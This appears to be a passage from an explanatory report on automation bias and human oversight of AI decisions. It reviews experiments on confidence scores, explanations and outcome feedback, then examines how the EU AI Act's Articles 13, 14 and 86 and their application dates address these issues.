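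Evidence is mixed on whether people use confidence figures this well. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which conveying uncertainty reduced reliance, but people who rely on AI less don't necessarily rely on it more appropriately. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell which outputs with the same score were right. But Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that uncertainty information did improve decisions.

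Khanna and colleagues' experiment suggests that explanations can undo some of the benefit of showing people probabilities. Some students saw a single diagnosis from the AI, and others saw probabilities for several. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students who saw probabilities gave the correct diagnosis 18% of the time, compared with 10% for those who saw a single diagnosis. With an explanation, the 18% fell to 12%. The researchers suggest that a convincing explanation makes an uncertain recommendation seem more certain than it is, and they recommend explaining only when the AI's confidence is high enough.

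Using the AI's confidence figures to choose which cases a person sees may work better than showing people the figures. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened in the visual puzzles if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was clearly ahead, and had otherwise used the participant's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, up from 60.5% when people saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. This estimate may be optimistic because it was calculated from existing answers and not tested with new people.

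**Feedback on outcomes** can teach an overseer where the AI tends to fail. It needs to include the cases in which she takes no action. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a doctor who never learns what happened to the patients she didn't biopsy keeps overruling a better machine. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment learned after every decision whether they had been right, but 20 decisions may be too few to reveal a pattern. Since everyone received this feedback, the experiment can't show how much it helped.

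Assurance from outside assessors addresses a reasonable suspicion that a developer has published only its good results. General approval would probably make people rely more on all of the AI's decisions, as support from coworkers may have done for the opaque model that DeStefano and colleagues studied. An assessor could help an overseer more by reporting accuracy separately for new and old scanners, because she would then know which scans to check most carefully.

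### What the EU's AI Act requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. Three of the Act's articles cover the information people receive.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough for its *deployers*, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately (quoted in RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*). The developer must also supply clear instructions that state the system's accuracy, according to DATUREX's *Art. 13 AI Act Transparency and provision of information to deployers*.

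The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. The system must also be provided in a way that enables them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much.

RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* sets out the right of people affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

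Most of this isn't in force yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted in 2026, set new dates for Articles 13 and 14. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the articles apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

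The right to an explanation in Article 86 falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk don't start until December 2027. People may therefore be unable to use the right in practice until then.

The accuracy figure under Article 13 should help a hospital decide whether to buy a system, but it won't help a doctor spot a wrong output unless the instructions also describe where the system performs badly. Article 13 sensibly aims to let deployers interpret outputs, but the experiments suggest an explanation could satisfy users and still make them worse at catching errors. A developer could check for this by measuring how often users follow right and wrong outputs, with and without the explanation.

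Being aware of automation bias may not help much either. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, a robot warned participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs, but they still reversed their answers most of the time when it disagreed. Students in Khanna and colleagues' study underestimated how much explanations would sway them. The freedom to overrule an output, which Article 14 also requires, helps only if the overseer recognises that the output is wrong.

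In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A hospital might use a well-documented system but show doctors its explanation before they have looked at the scan. Xu and colleagues found that seeing the explanation first makes people more deferential.

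Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker would accept 30% of wrong identifications, and their errors are unrelated, both would accept only 9%. This protects people less if both checkers see the same persuasive explanation, because they are then likely to make the same mistakes.

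The case for Article 86 doesn't depend on explanations making overseers better. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. An applicant who learns that a bank refused her loan because of a missed payment can check whether she missed it, but she couldn't check a statement that the system "considered her financial history". She may have better information about the payment than the AI or its overseer, so the bank's explanation could expose an error that neither had caught.
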